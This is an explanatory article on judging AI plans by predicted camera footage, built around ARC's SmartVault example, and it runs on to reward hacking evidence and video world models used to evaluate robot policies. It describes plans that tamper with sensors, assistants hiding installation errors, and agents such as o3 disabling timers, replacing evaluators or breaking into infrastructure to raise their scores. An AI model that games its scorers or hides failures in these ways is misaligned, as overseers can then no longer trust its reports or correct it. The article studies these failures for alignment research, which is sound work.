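# Judging AI plans by predicted camera footage when the cameras can be tampered with

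## The SmartVault: a predictor, a planner and a human viewer

People can supervise an AI system's plans by watching forecasts of what the plans would lead to. The system predicts the video a camera would record if a plan were carried out, and a person uses that video to approve or reject the plan, without having to understand the plan itself. A known weakness is that some plans change what the camera shows without achieving what the viewer wants, and an accurate forecast of such a plan looks the same as a forecast of success.

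The best-known example of the problem is the SmartVault, an imaginary security system that guards a jewel. It comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making advanced AI systems do what people intend. The three call the SmartVault a "simplified caricature", and they use it because they expect the same difficulty in AI systems that do far more important work.

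### The building and the camera

The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators (devices that a computer can move or switch, such as locks and motorised doors). The right combination of actions could stop even very sophisticated robbers, but the diamond's owner does not know how to find it. The owner can watch the room through a camera and follow a few of the simplest action sequences, but most sequences are too complicated for any person to trace from start to finish. So the owner designs an AI system to run the actuators.

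The *world state* is what is actually the case, whether or not any sensor records it. For example, the diamond may be on its pedestal, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. An *observation* is a sensor's output, here the frames from a camera. The world state includes the condition of the camera itself, such as whether someone has cut its cable or covered its lens. The frames may or may not show that this has happened.

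Christiano and colleagues consider only cases in which questions about the state of the world have clear answers, and set aside puzzles about what "the same diamond" means. Everyone would agree that a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off has stolen it. It is less clear whether it would still be the same diamond if someone replaced its atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years.

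### How the system chooses a plan

The central component is the *predictor*, a learned model that takes past footage and a plan and forecasts the footage that will follow, called the *predicted footage*. Training it requires no human judgement, because engineers can run some actions, record what the camera shows, and adjust the model until its forecasts match the recordings.

People then watch predicted footage and rate it. They give a good rating if the diamond is on the pedestal at the end and a bad one if the pedestal is bare. These ratings are the system's only information about what people want. The system needs a score for every plan it considers, and people can't watch that many videos, so a second model learns to predict their ratings.

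The last part is the *planner*, which searches for plans whose predicted footage will get good ratings. The simplest, brute-force planner goes through every possible action sequence, gets a forecast of the footage for each, scores the forecast with the rating model, and keeps the plan with the best score. Christiano and colleagues ask the reader to imagine this version, and they let the system commit to its whole plan at once. A practical system would act, look at the result and plan again, and it would probably also use learned shortcuts to focus on promising sequences. Christiano and colleagues leave out these complications because they do not think the basic picture depends on them.

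An earlier post by Christiano, *My research methodology*, describes nearly the same arrangement without the vault. An AI system sees the world through a set of cameras and sends out motor commands, people rate the videos that its model predicts, and the system searches for plans that lead to videos people like. Christiano also suggests spending perhaps a tenth of the budget on having people evaluate whatever the current planner comes up with, so that the rating model, which predicts people's judgements, keeps learning from the kind of plan the planner favours. This corrects the rating model where it misjudges what people would say about a video, but people still have only the video to look at.

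### The loop as a formula

Let *s* be the world state before anything happens and *a* a plan. Carrying out the plan turns *s* into a new world state, T(*s*, *a*), and the camera C turns that state into footage:

*o* = C(T(*s*, *a*))

The predictor P has to forecast this footage without any direct access to *s*. It has the past footage, *o*₀, and the plan:

*ô* = P(*o*₀, *a*)

The planner then picks the plan with the best-rated forecast, where H is the rating that a person would give, or the rating model's estimate of it:

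*a*\* = the plan *a* for which H(P(*o*₀, *a*)) is highest

The owner instead cares about the value of the world state that the plan actually brings about, which we can write as V(T(*s*, *a*)). Neither V nor *s* appears in the line that picks the plan. (This is also true if the predictor gives probabilities over many possible videos and the planner averages H over them.) Even if the predictor were perfect, so that *ô* equalled *o* for every plan, the planner would maximize H(C(T(*s*, *a*))), which depends on the world state only through the camera footage. Two plans that produce the same footage would therefore get the same rating, regardless of what each does with the diamond.

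Letting the raters see the plan as well as the video would make the rating H(*o*, *a*), which still does not depend on the world state. The example also assumes that people cannot understand the plans that matter most.

A reader's comment on *ARC's first technical report*, the post in which the Alignment Research Center announced the work, describes how the viewer judges an image. The viewer has opinions about world states but sees only the image, so the viewer infers which state most probably produced it and judges that state. In ordinary life, this usually makes H agree with V, because pictures of diamonds on pedestals nearly always come from diamonds on pedestals. But many different world states can produce the same image, and the viewer chooses among them using a sense of which states are common. The planner has no reason to stay among the common states, and a search for high ratings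 will tend to lead it away from them.

### Why people would want such a scheme

An outcome can be easy to judge even when the plan behind it is not. A patient can tell that a fever has gone without knowing any pharmacology, and the vault's owner can recognise a safe diamond on a screen without knowing how forty actuators worked together to keep it there. If people only have to judge results, they can use a planner that is much better than they are at operating the building.

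The obvious alternative is to run only plans that a person can follow. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the danger, but they worry that choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences could turn out to be very effective. People would then have strong incentives to build such systems, and somebody might deploy them even at significant risk. This argument depends on an empirical guess about how much performance people would lose by insisting on plans they understand. If they would lose very little, the scheme would lose most of its appeal, and there would be much less reason to study it. For a vault under attack by skilled thieves, they would plausibly lose a lot, since the thieves may use methods that the owner doesn't understand.

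In the comments on the announcement, Cotra wrote that people may be unable to understand how the diamond disappeared, perhaps because the robber used some complicated new technology. She and her co-authors still expect a solution to cover that case, as long as people can understand the outcome, namely that the diamond is no longer in the room.

### A plan that earns the same rating as success

Here are four plans that the planner might try on a night when a robber is on the way.

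| Plan | World state afterwards | Predicted footage at the end | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Diamond gone | Bare pedestal | Bad |
| Trap the robber at the door | Diamond on the pedestal | Diamond on the pedestal | Good |
| Swap the diamond for a convincing fake | Diamond gone | Diamond on the pedestal | Good |
| Feed the camera a picture of the untouched room | Diamond gone | Diamond on the pedestal | Good |

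In the last two rows, the owner loses the diamond even though no part of the system malfunctions. The predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show, the viewers honestly rate what they see, the rating model reproduces their ratings, and the planner returns a plan with a top score.

The two bad plans are both cases of *sensor tampering*, which is any action that makes a sensor report something other than what it is there to measure. The fake diamond counts even though the camera in that row is working perfectly, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains why. The paper studies systems that learn to collect a numerical reward, and in its model the reward function receives only an observation of the state. The designers rely on some relationship between that observation and the features of the world that matter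 for the task. Some variation in the relationship is harmless. For example, when a robot turns its head, its camera shows a different part of the room. The paper defines tampering as changing the relationship beyond its intended range. In one of its examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

They also discuss a picture placed in front of a camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but its relationship to the thing people wanted to know about has changed. Everitt and colleagues define that relationship, loosely, by asking what would happen to the observation if someone altered the relevant feature a moment earlier. In a working vault, taking the diamond away changes the frames. With a good fake on the pedestal, the frames would stay the same wherever the real diamond was. Christiano and colleagues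 mention the fake and the tampered camera as separate possibilities, but by this test they are the same kind of failure.

Someone other than the planner can also tamper with the camera. In a retelling on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. The system trains on millions of simulated burglaries, and after each run people reward or punish it according to whether they can see the diamond. When the photo hides a theft, they reward the system, so training pushes it towards helping thieves tape photos to cameras. Alexander stresses that the system might be able to stop the thief easily. In the SmartVault, people rate a forecast before the plan runs, but their verdict still depends on the picture.

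An attentive viewer might notice a photo placed over the lens, but *My research methodology* describes tampering that is harder to detect. A plan might set configuration files so that they open a security hole no human reviewer can recognise, then send an innocuous-looking email that enlists an outside attacker to corrupt the cameras. Other kinds of sensor can be corrupted too. An AI system designing a new computing cluster, for example, could corrupt the benchmarks its owners use to estimate the cluster's performance.

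### A method built on worst cases

Christiano and colleagues do not claim that any particular story of this kind is likely. They want to find a way to train the predictor to also answer questions about what is happening off screen, and they test ideas on paper through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker then describes a possible world in which that strategy produces a model that gives a plainly wrong answer, even though the model internally uses the information needed for the right one. The builder must then either show that this world is implausible or self-contradictory, or propose a new strategy.

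So a strategy can fail this test because of a single strange case. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives two reasons for being this strict. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after the systems become able to, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. The work also goes faster, because researchers can reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one. However, the game gives no estimate of how often a defeated strategy would have worked in practice. When the paper was written, it was an open question whether any strategy could survive every world that a breaker might describe, and Christiano put the chance at perhaps 50%.

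## How footage and the world come apart, and why searching for good-looking plans makes it worse

The vault's owner can misjudge a plan for two unrelated reasons. The first is *prediction error*, the difference between the predicted footage and the footage the camera later records. The second is the *observation gap*, the difference between what the camera shows and the state of the world. The observation gap remains even when the forecast is perfect, because the predictor can correctly forecast misleading footage.

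The predictor makes an error if it forecasts a diamond on the pedestal and the next morning's recording shows a bare pedestal. But if the forecast and the recording both show a diamond, the prediction error is zero, even if a robber has taken the real one.

In the symbols used for the SmartVault, the owner's total mistake about a plan is H(*ô*) − V(T(*s*, *a*)), the rating of the forecast minus the true value of the outcome. Adding and subtracting H(*o*), the rating of the footage the camera really records, splits the mistake into two parts:

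H(*ô*) − V(T(*s*, *a*)) = [H(*ô*) − H(*o*)] + [H(*o*) − V(T(*s*, *a*))]

The part that contains *ô* comes from prediction error, and the rest is the observation gap. More data, a bigger model or longer training can shrink the prediction-error part towards zero, but they don't change the observation gap, because *ô* doesn't appear in it.

Prediction error is also much easier to find than the observation gap. After a plan has run, engineers compare the forecast with the recording and train the predictor to reduce the difference. They can't compare the recording with the actual state of the vault unless somebody goes in and looks. A developer could therefore publish better and better accuracy figures for a predictor however large the observation gap was.

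A more accurate predictor can even make the outcome worse. Suppose a plan involves taping a photograph of a diamond over the lens. A crude predictor with no such example in its training data might forecast a black screen, and the planner would discard the plan. An accurate predictor forecasts a diamond, because the camera will show one, and the planner ranks the plan first. Today's video models still make many prediction errors, which a planner can also exploit, but fixing those errors would not prevent tampering.

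### Where the picture stops following the world

When a viewer sees a diamond on the screen, the ordinary explanation is that light bounced off the diamond into the lens, photodetectors turned the light into a signal, and the signal traveled to the screen. In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues list other sequences of events that would produce the same footage. Their camera films people who ought to be safe and happy, but most of the list also applies to the diamond in the vault.

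| What breaks | Case in the appendix | A version in the vault |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | The data do not come from the camera | A computer sends last night's recording to the screen |
| The sensor | The photodetectors fail | The detectors freeze on the image they held at dusk |
| The view | The camera points at a moving picture | A robber mounts a display in front of the lens |
| The object | Automata built to look like people | A glass copy stands on the pedestal |
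| The behaviour | Real people, trained to act happy | A guard in the robbers' pay walks his usual rounds |

The list also includes stranger cases, such as one where the original people are still there but tiny computers control some of their neurons. Christiano and colleagues make a point more important than any single case, which is that these scenes can look normal only because someone did additional work. A display in front of a lens could show almost anything, so it will show an untouched vault only if someone has carefully produced that picture.

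A photodetector that breaks by itself will usually give a black frame or noise, which the viewer will notice. But when a planner chooses among plans by their predicted footage, it discards the plans in which faked footage looks fake and keeps the ones in which it looks right. The planner can therefore choose a plan that deceives the viewer even if nobody programmed it to deceive.

Footage can also mislead without any tampering, when something that matters happens out of frame or after the recording ends. Suppose the camera covers the pedestal and a few metres of floor. One plan might save the diamond by filling the corridor outside with gas while a guard is still in it. Another might keep the thieves out until the recording ends at dawn and leave the doors open afterwards. In both cases the camera works as its makers intended. Everitt and colleagues count something as tampering when it changes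 how the observation responds to the feature people care about. Neither plan does that, because the footage never depended on what happened in the corridor or after dawn.

The search judges plans only by their predicted footage, so harm out of frame will turn up about as often as it does among effective plans generally, and more often if it helps produce good footage. Tampering improves the footage directly, so the search selects for it. The rest of the argument is about tampering, but a planner that never touched a sensor could still do a great deal of damage in the corridor.

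### The argument, premise by premise

The case against searching for good-looking plans rests on these premises:

1. Some of the plans available to the planner tamper with the sensor.
2. The predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after the tampering.
3. The rating depends on the footage alone.
4. The planner carries out the plan with the highest rating.

These four show only that a tampering plan can win, since it may tie with an honest one. To show that it will win, we must also assume that footage from a tampered camera gets a slightly better rating than footage of a successful defence.

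Even a good honest defence sometimes fails to stop a thief, so a careful predictor will put some probability on footage of an empty pedestal, whatever the locks and doors do. It will put almost none on that footage if the plan is to show the camera a photograph of a full pedestal. A planner that averages the rating over the possible videos will therefore prefer the photograph, because it produces good footage more reliably. This advantage vanishes when honest success is practically certain, and the choice then depends on how the planner breaks ties.

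### A million plans

An invented example shows how much the strength of the search matters. Suppose the planner can choose among 1,000,000 plans:

- 10,000 protect the diamond, and each has a 0.90 predicted chance of approval.
- 100 tamper with the camera and let the robber take the diamond, and each has a 0.999 predicted chance of approval.
- The remaining 989,900 do nothing useful, and each has a 0.01 predicted chance of approval, for the nights when the robber gives up.

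Suppose all these forecasts are exactly right. A plan picked at random has a 0.01% chance of tampering (100 in 1,000,000). A plan picked at random from those with a predicted chance above 0.5 has about a 1% chance of tampering (100 in 10,100). The top-rated plan always tampers. These differences come only from the rule for choosing a plan, since the plans, the predictor and the viewers are the same in each case.

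Real planners don't look at every plan. Suppose instead that the planner draws some number of plans at random and runs the best-rated one.

| Plans drawn | Chance the winner tampers | Average predicted approval | Chance the diamond survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 58% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 91% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 96% | 33% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | Almost nil |

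Searching helps at first, because a planner that draws only ten plans will rarely find one that protects anything. The diamond is safest at about 460 draws, where it survives 85% of the time. After that, more searching mostly gives the planner more chances to find a tampering plan. Predicted approval keeps rising throughout the table, so an owner who tracked only the ratings would have no reason to stop at 460.

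Different numbers would move the peak, and if there were no tampering plans, more search would never hurt. But if tampering plans exist and score slightly better than plans that don't tamper, a strong enough search will find them, however rare they are.

### Ways the argument could fail

Tampering might be impossible, for example if the planner controls only the door locks and the camera hangs outside on its own cable. It might also be possible but harder than the task itself. On a quiet night with no robber about, doing nothing almost certainly leaves the diamond on the pedestal, so tampering with the camera offers no advantage. The danger therefore lies mainly in tasks that are hard compared with corrupting their measurements, which are also the tasks for which people most want a powerful planner. Adding sensors or making them sturdier is an attempt to make that corruption harder.

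AI agents that write software provide a little evidence on relative difficulty. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, a model from OpenAI. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses "reward hacking" to mean getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks. The model could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks, which METR thinks may have made the program easier to get around. METR adds that those tasks may have been harder and that they used different supporting software. Easier tampering and a harder task would both fit the argument, but a difference in software would not. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

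The predictor may also be unable to forecast tampered footage, because its training recordings might contain hardly any tampering. This inability would offer some protection against choosing plans that tamper with the cameras, but it is hard to rely on. Engineers have a strong incentive to improve the predictor on unusual plans, since those include the clever ones they want it to judge.

A weak search is safer too, as the table shows. In the example, a planner that draws a hundred plans tampers only 1% of the time. But that figure assumes it draws plans at random. A practical planner learns to favour the kinds of plan that scored well before. If a few of those were tampering plans that nobody caught, it would learn to favour tampering.

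### Choosing at random among acceptable plans

Because the trouble comes from running the top-rated plan, one remedy is *quantilization*, which means choosing at random from the best-rated fraction of plans. The planner starts from a *base distribution*, a way of drawing plans that people consider reasonably safe. It then keeps the top fraction *q* by rating and picks one of those plans at random.

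The method guarantees that if bad plans make up a share *p* of the base distribution, they make up at most *p*/*q* of the top fraction *q*, even if all of them get into it. In the example, *p* is 0.0001. With *q* at 1%, the planner draws from 10,000 plans, of which 100 tamper, so the risk is 1%. With *q* at 0.1%, it draws from 1,000 plans and the risk is 10%. With *q* at 10%, the risk falls to 0.1%, but most of the pool is useless and the diamond survives only about 10% of the time.

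With the remedy at the 1% setting, the diamond survives 89% of the time, against 90% for a planner that knew which plans were honest. Caution reduces performance so little here because honest plans are plentiful and all equally good. When the best honest plan is much better than the ordinary ones, a random draw would usually miss it.

The guarantee is of little use when few plans actually protect the diamond. Suppose a more skilled robber arrives and only 10 plans in the million still protect it, while 100 still tamper. A plan chosen at random from those rated above 0.5 now has a 91% chance (100 in 110) of tampering. The risk depends on the ratio of tampering plans to good ones, which nobody can determine from the footage.

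The risk also accumulates over repeated use. If each night carries an independent 1% risk of a tampering plan, the chance of at least one in a hundred nights is 63%. The base distribution also has to be fairly harmless to begin with. If it comes from a model that engineers trained on earlier high-scoring plans, *p* may already be large.

Quantilization still lowers the risk where its assumptions hold. Christiano and colleagues set aside "milder forms of optimization" in their own work and instead want to keep the search at full strength while removing its incentive to undermine the sensors.

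### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

Trained systems exploited the observation gap years before the SmartVault. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind's safety team, for learning a goal from people's choices. Occasionally, a person watches two short video clips of the system's behaviour and picks the one closer to what they want. The system fits a reward function to these choices and trains to earn that reward. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated figure a backflip. The paper behind the post, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, reports solving complex tasks with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

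OpenAI also trained a robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help viewers judge depth.

The viewers in this case were watching clips of what the robot had actually done, so the whole mistake was observation gap, with no prediction error. Repeatedly rewarding whatever looked right was enough to cause it, even though nobody had touched the camera and no planner had compared a million options. This is only one anecdote, though, and the post doesn't give a count of such cases. The fix also depended on somebody noticing that the grasp was fake.

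### What ratings teach when the viewer sees only part

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what this kind of training leads to in general. It covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, a family of methods that includes OpenAI's and that developers also use on chatbots. In the paper's model, every sequence of world states has a true value, G. The viewer sees only observations, forms a belief about what happened, and rates the sequence by its expected value under that belief, G_obs. Ordinary training then finds the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs. In the vault, G corresponds to V and G_obs to the rating of the real footage.

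They define two errors for each sequence:

- Overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- Underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with some reference policy, if its average E⁺ and average G_obs are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average E⁻ and average G are both lower, meaning that the viewer gets a fairer impression but the results are worse. The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting reporting last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss with the adviser what to do next.

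Lang and colleagues then prove that whenever training on partial views favours a policy that isn't truly best, that policy has at least one of these faults. They assume that a given state always produces the same observation. They compare the trained policy with a truly best one, where neither is best by the other's standard. By definition, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻ for any sequence. The trained policy has a higher average G_obs than the truly best one and a lower average G, so its average E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification, or both.

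A small example shows both problems. An assistant must install some software, and the viewer sees only the log. The assistant can skip the installation, try it with error messages switched on, or try it with a command that discards them. If the log contains nothing about the software, the viewer assigns probability p_hide to a hidden failure and the remaining probability to the assistant never having tried.

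Suppose skipping the job is worth 0, a failed installation is worth −5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. (These values are illustrative, but they fit the overestimates and underestimates that Lang and colleagues report.) The viewer then values a silent log at −6 × p_hide. If p_hide is 0.5, a silent log gets −3 and a visible error gets −5, so training teaches the assistant to hide its errors. A hidden failure is actually worth −6, so the viewer overestimates it by 3.

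Hiding no longer benefits the assistant once p_hide is above 5/6, or about 0.83. This supports one objection to the premise about ratings, that suspicious viewers could mark down footage that proves too little. But suspicion can also lead the assistant to make worse choices. In one experiment, p_hide is 0.9 and the right choice is not to attempt the installation. That choice produces a silent log, which the viewer rates −5.4, so the assistant learns to attempt the installation and let the viewer see any failures. In the vault, a very suspicious owner might get a planner that keeps the diamond under a spotlight in front of the lens when a steel box would be safer.

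Lang and colleagues tested whether training can account for what the viewer believes, using four small experiments in which ordinary training always missed the best policy. Training that accounted for the viewer's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed the error messages, so no number of ratings is enough to learn how much people dislike the suppression. The researchers also prove a more general result. Even with unlimited ratings and perfect knowledge of the viewer's beliefs, several sets of values may fit the ratings equally well, and some of them can favour unsafe behaviour.

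The gap between G_obs and G closes, on average, for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly which policy produced the footage and how the environment works. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it helps explain why a viewer should trust identical videos to very different degrees, depending on how hard someone searched for the plans behind them. If a plan chosen at random from the million leads to footage of a safe diamond, the chance that the footage is false is about 0.5%. If the top-rated plan leads to the same footage, the chance is 100%.

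### AI agents that corrupt their own scores

Newer and more plentiful evidence comes from AI agents whose work is scored by a program. The scoring program corresponds to the camera, and the finished work to the diamond. These agents don't choose plans by predicting video, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what a predictor would foresee. But it does help show whether AI systems can find and carry out tampering plans, and whether pressure for a high score leads them to do so.

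Some of the cases are literal sensor tampering. When METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, the model found the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a function the timer needed to measure real running time. In another task it redefined what "equal" means, so that any comparison with the right answer came out true. In a third it replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score. METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan for the graphics chip followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

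More recent models also cheat, though often by stealing the answer without altering the scorer. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. For example, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes, as someone who saw only the scores would have done, gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement.

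R&D World reports that OpenAI's own system card for the model mentions "fabricating research results". IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes a trick even closer to holding a picture in front of the camera. A researcher at the Center for AI Safety told the publication that an agent might use image generation to fake a 3D rendering.

The clearest figures on the size of the gap come from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited 1,518 records of their attempts individually. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were false. A stern prompt listing forbidden behaviours cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more with this prompt, and much of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the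 web to probing the test's infrastructure.

Some evidence suggests that more optimisation makes this worse, as the million plans would suggest. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in which stronger optimisation raised the measured reward while the intended performance fell. In its own tests, older models cheated less than new ones on matched tasks, even when they found an opportunity. But the trend isn't uniform, and among nine current agents the rate of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The wording of the task also mattered a lot. In a chess task, changing one sentence in the instructions made the rate fall sharply. Most of this cheating consisted of reading planted answers, so the benchmark measures willingness to take a shortcut better than skill at falsifying a measurement.

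An obstacle between the agent and the scorer does not always stop the agent. Phan and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards in an evaluation, compromised research infrastructure and then broke into another company, Hugging Face. Investigators identified reward gaming as a contributing factor. Putting a camera on a separate cable likewise protects it only if the planner can't reach the cable.

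Other tests have found low rates for some models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan recorded reward hacking in 0.8% of cases for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate may mean that a model has stopped cheating, or that it has started cheating in ways the test misses. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, and wrote that it could become more concerned about future models if they misbehaved much less.

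## Video models as judges of robot plans today

Robotics groups already run much of the SmartVault loop with real machines. Their predictor is a *video world model*, which takes images of a scene and a series of robot actions and generates video of what would follow. A person or a *vision-language model* (an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text) then judges from the video whether the robot completed its task. Groups do this mainly because testing on hardware is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of one robot system in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work.

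Unlike the vault's owner, who judges a single plan, most of these groups judge a policy. The policy takes a frame and outputs a movement, the video model generates the frames that follow, and the policy uses those to output its next movement. After many such runs, the researchers compare the predicted success rate with the rate on the real robot.

Most of the groups also tested policies that had learned largely from recordings of robots doing the tasks, with no planner searching for the actions that would look best on video. But planning inside a video model is already possible. The Decoder article *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes a model that Nvidia pre-trained on 44,000 hours of first-person human video and that supports both policy evaluation and planning.

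### Gemini Robotics policies in a Veo simulator

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team further trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings. The resulting model takes the current camera images and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the frames that the cameras would record as the robot moves through those poses. The robot has two arms and four cameras, with one camera above, one at the side and one on each wrist. The team tiles the four views into a single picture so that the model predicts them together.

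The main test used five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box, with 80 combinations of starting scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. The team compared eight versions of a policy. For each scene, it gave the video model the first real frame from the four cameras, ran the policy and the model together for eight seconds, and had people mark the clip as a success or a failure. The team ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots across all its experiments.

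The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and predicted success rose roughly linearly with real success. However, the predicted rates were lower than the real ones.

The researchers then tested unfamiliar scenes. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or a new object to pick up, and rebuilt the edited scenes physically. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least, the cloth more, and the new object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86.

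The simulator also exposed some dangerous behaviour. In simulation, the policy touched a person's hand with the gripper when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same things when the team set up the same scenes with props. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the simulator misses a danger or predicts one that isn't there.

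### What a high correlation measures

Researchers usually report the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predicted and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, and the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which measures errors in ranking. To compute the MMRV, they compare each policy with every policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, take the largest difference in real success rate, and average these differences over all the policies. A perfect ranking gives 0.

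Neither the correlation nor the MMRV measures how close the predicted success rates are to the real ones. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, and the simulator predicts 40%, 30% and 20%. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, but the predictions are wrong by 30 percentage points on average. If the simulator instead predicts 50%, 55% and 20%, it ranks the best two policies in the wrong order. Those two each have a violation of 0.20, the third has none, and the MMRV is about 0.13.

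Other groups have reported higher correlations than the DeepMind team's 0.86. Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, tested a model made by their employer, Runway, which sells access to video models. The test in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) is closer to the vault because the video model receives the first image and the policy's action sequence, and the policy does not react to the generated frames. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* pairs a video model with a vision-language model that follows a written scoring guide. *RoboScape* (2025) compares results in its video model with results in a conventional software simulator, using versions of one policy saved at different stages of training.

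| Study | Policies | Generated clips | Judge | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 8 | 1,450 | About 10 people per clip | Real robots | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 540 | GPT-5 | Real robots | 0.983 |
| *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* | 8 | 4,188 | Vision-language model | Real robots | 0.989 |
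| *RoboScape* | Versions of one policy | 100 runs | People | A simulator | 0.953 |

The three comparisons with real robots are not fully independent, because all of them draw on RoboArena, a public benchmark for robot policies. Each also covers only six or eight policies, so a few very good or very bad ones can produce most of the correlation. Chen and colleagues' graders identified the best and worst policies but made some small errors in ranking the other six. The company describes its study as a test of ranking and says it's still working on absolute success rates.

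Video models can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a test of three policies on 17 tasks inside five video models. In one setting, some of the models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots.

Some of the disagreement between predicted and real success rates comes from having few real runs. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877, using 50 simulated and 20 real runs for each policy. With 20 runs, the measured success rate of a policy that truly succeeds half the time will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would not match it exactly.

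### Predicted rates that are too low or too high

The DeepMind simulator was too pessimistic, but others are too optimistic. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both video models it compared made tasks easier for the policies than they were in reality.

If a video model underrated every plan equally, a planner would still choose the right one, but errors that vary between plans can change their ranking. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found errors that varied in this way. The researchers trained a video model on robot recordings that included runs of the policy OpenVLA, had GPT-4o judge the clips, and compared the results with LIBERO, a conventional simulator that can report whether a task succeeded. The video model underestimated OpenVLA on all four groups of tasks, by 16 to 31 points. When the researchers added random noise to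 the policy's actions, its actual performance collapsed, and the model overestimated every noisy version.

| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of the four groups | 67% | 42% |
| With a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With a lot of noise | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the model preserves rankings, which is true within each of their two experiments. But the first row of this table combines the experiments by averaging their four groups of tasks equally, and there the slightly noisy policy has a higher predicted success rate than the original. The uncertainty on that policy's prediction is about 15 points, so the order of the two predictions may be due to chance, but the predictions still don't show a real gap of nearly 60 points. The researchers suggest that the model is more likely to invent successful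 outcomes when the actions are unlike those in its training data. A planner searching for a clever new plan would spend much of its time considering such actions.

*WorldGym*, the later version of this work, reports that success rates for real-robot policies correlate highly with their rates in the real world.

### What goes wrong in the footage

Some errors are visible in the generated footage. In one DeepMind clip, a new object appears while the gripper is handling a different one. Quevedo and colleagues show an orange that disappears and an object that turns into something else. They suspect the training recordings contain far fewer frames of a gripper touching things than of a gripper simply moving.

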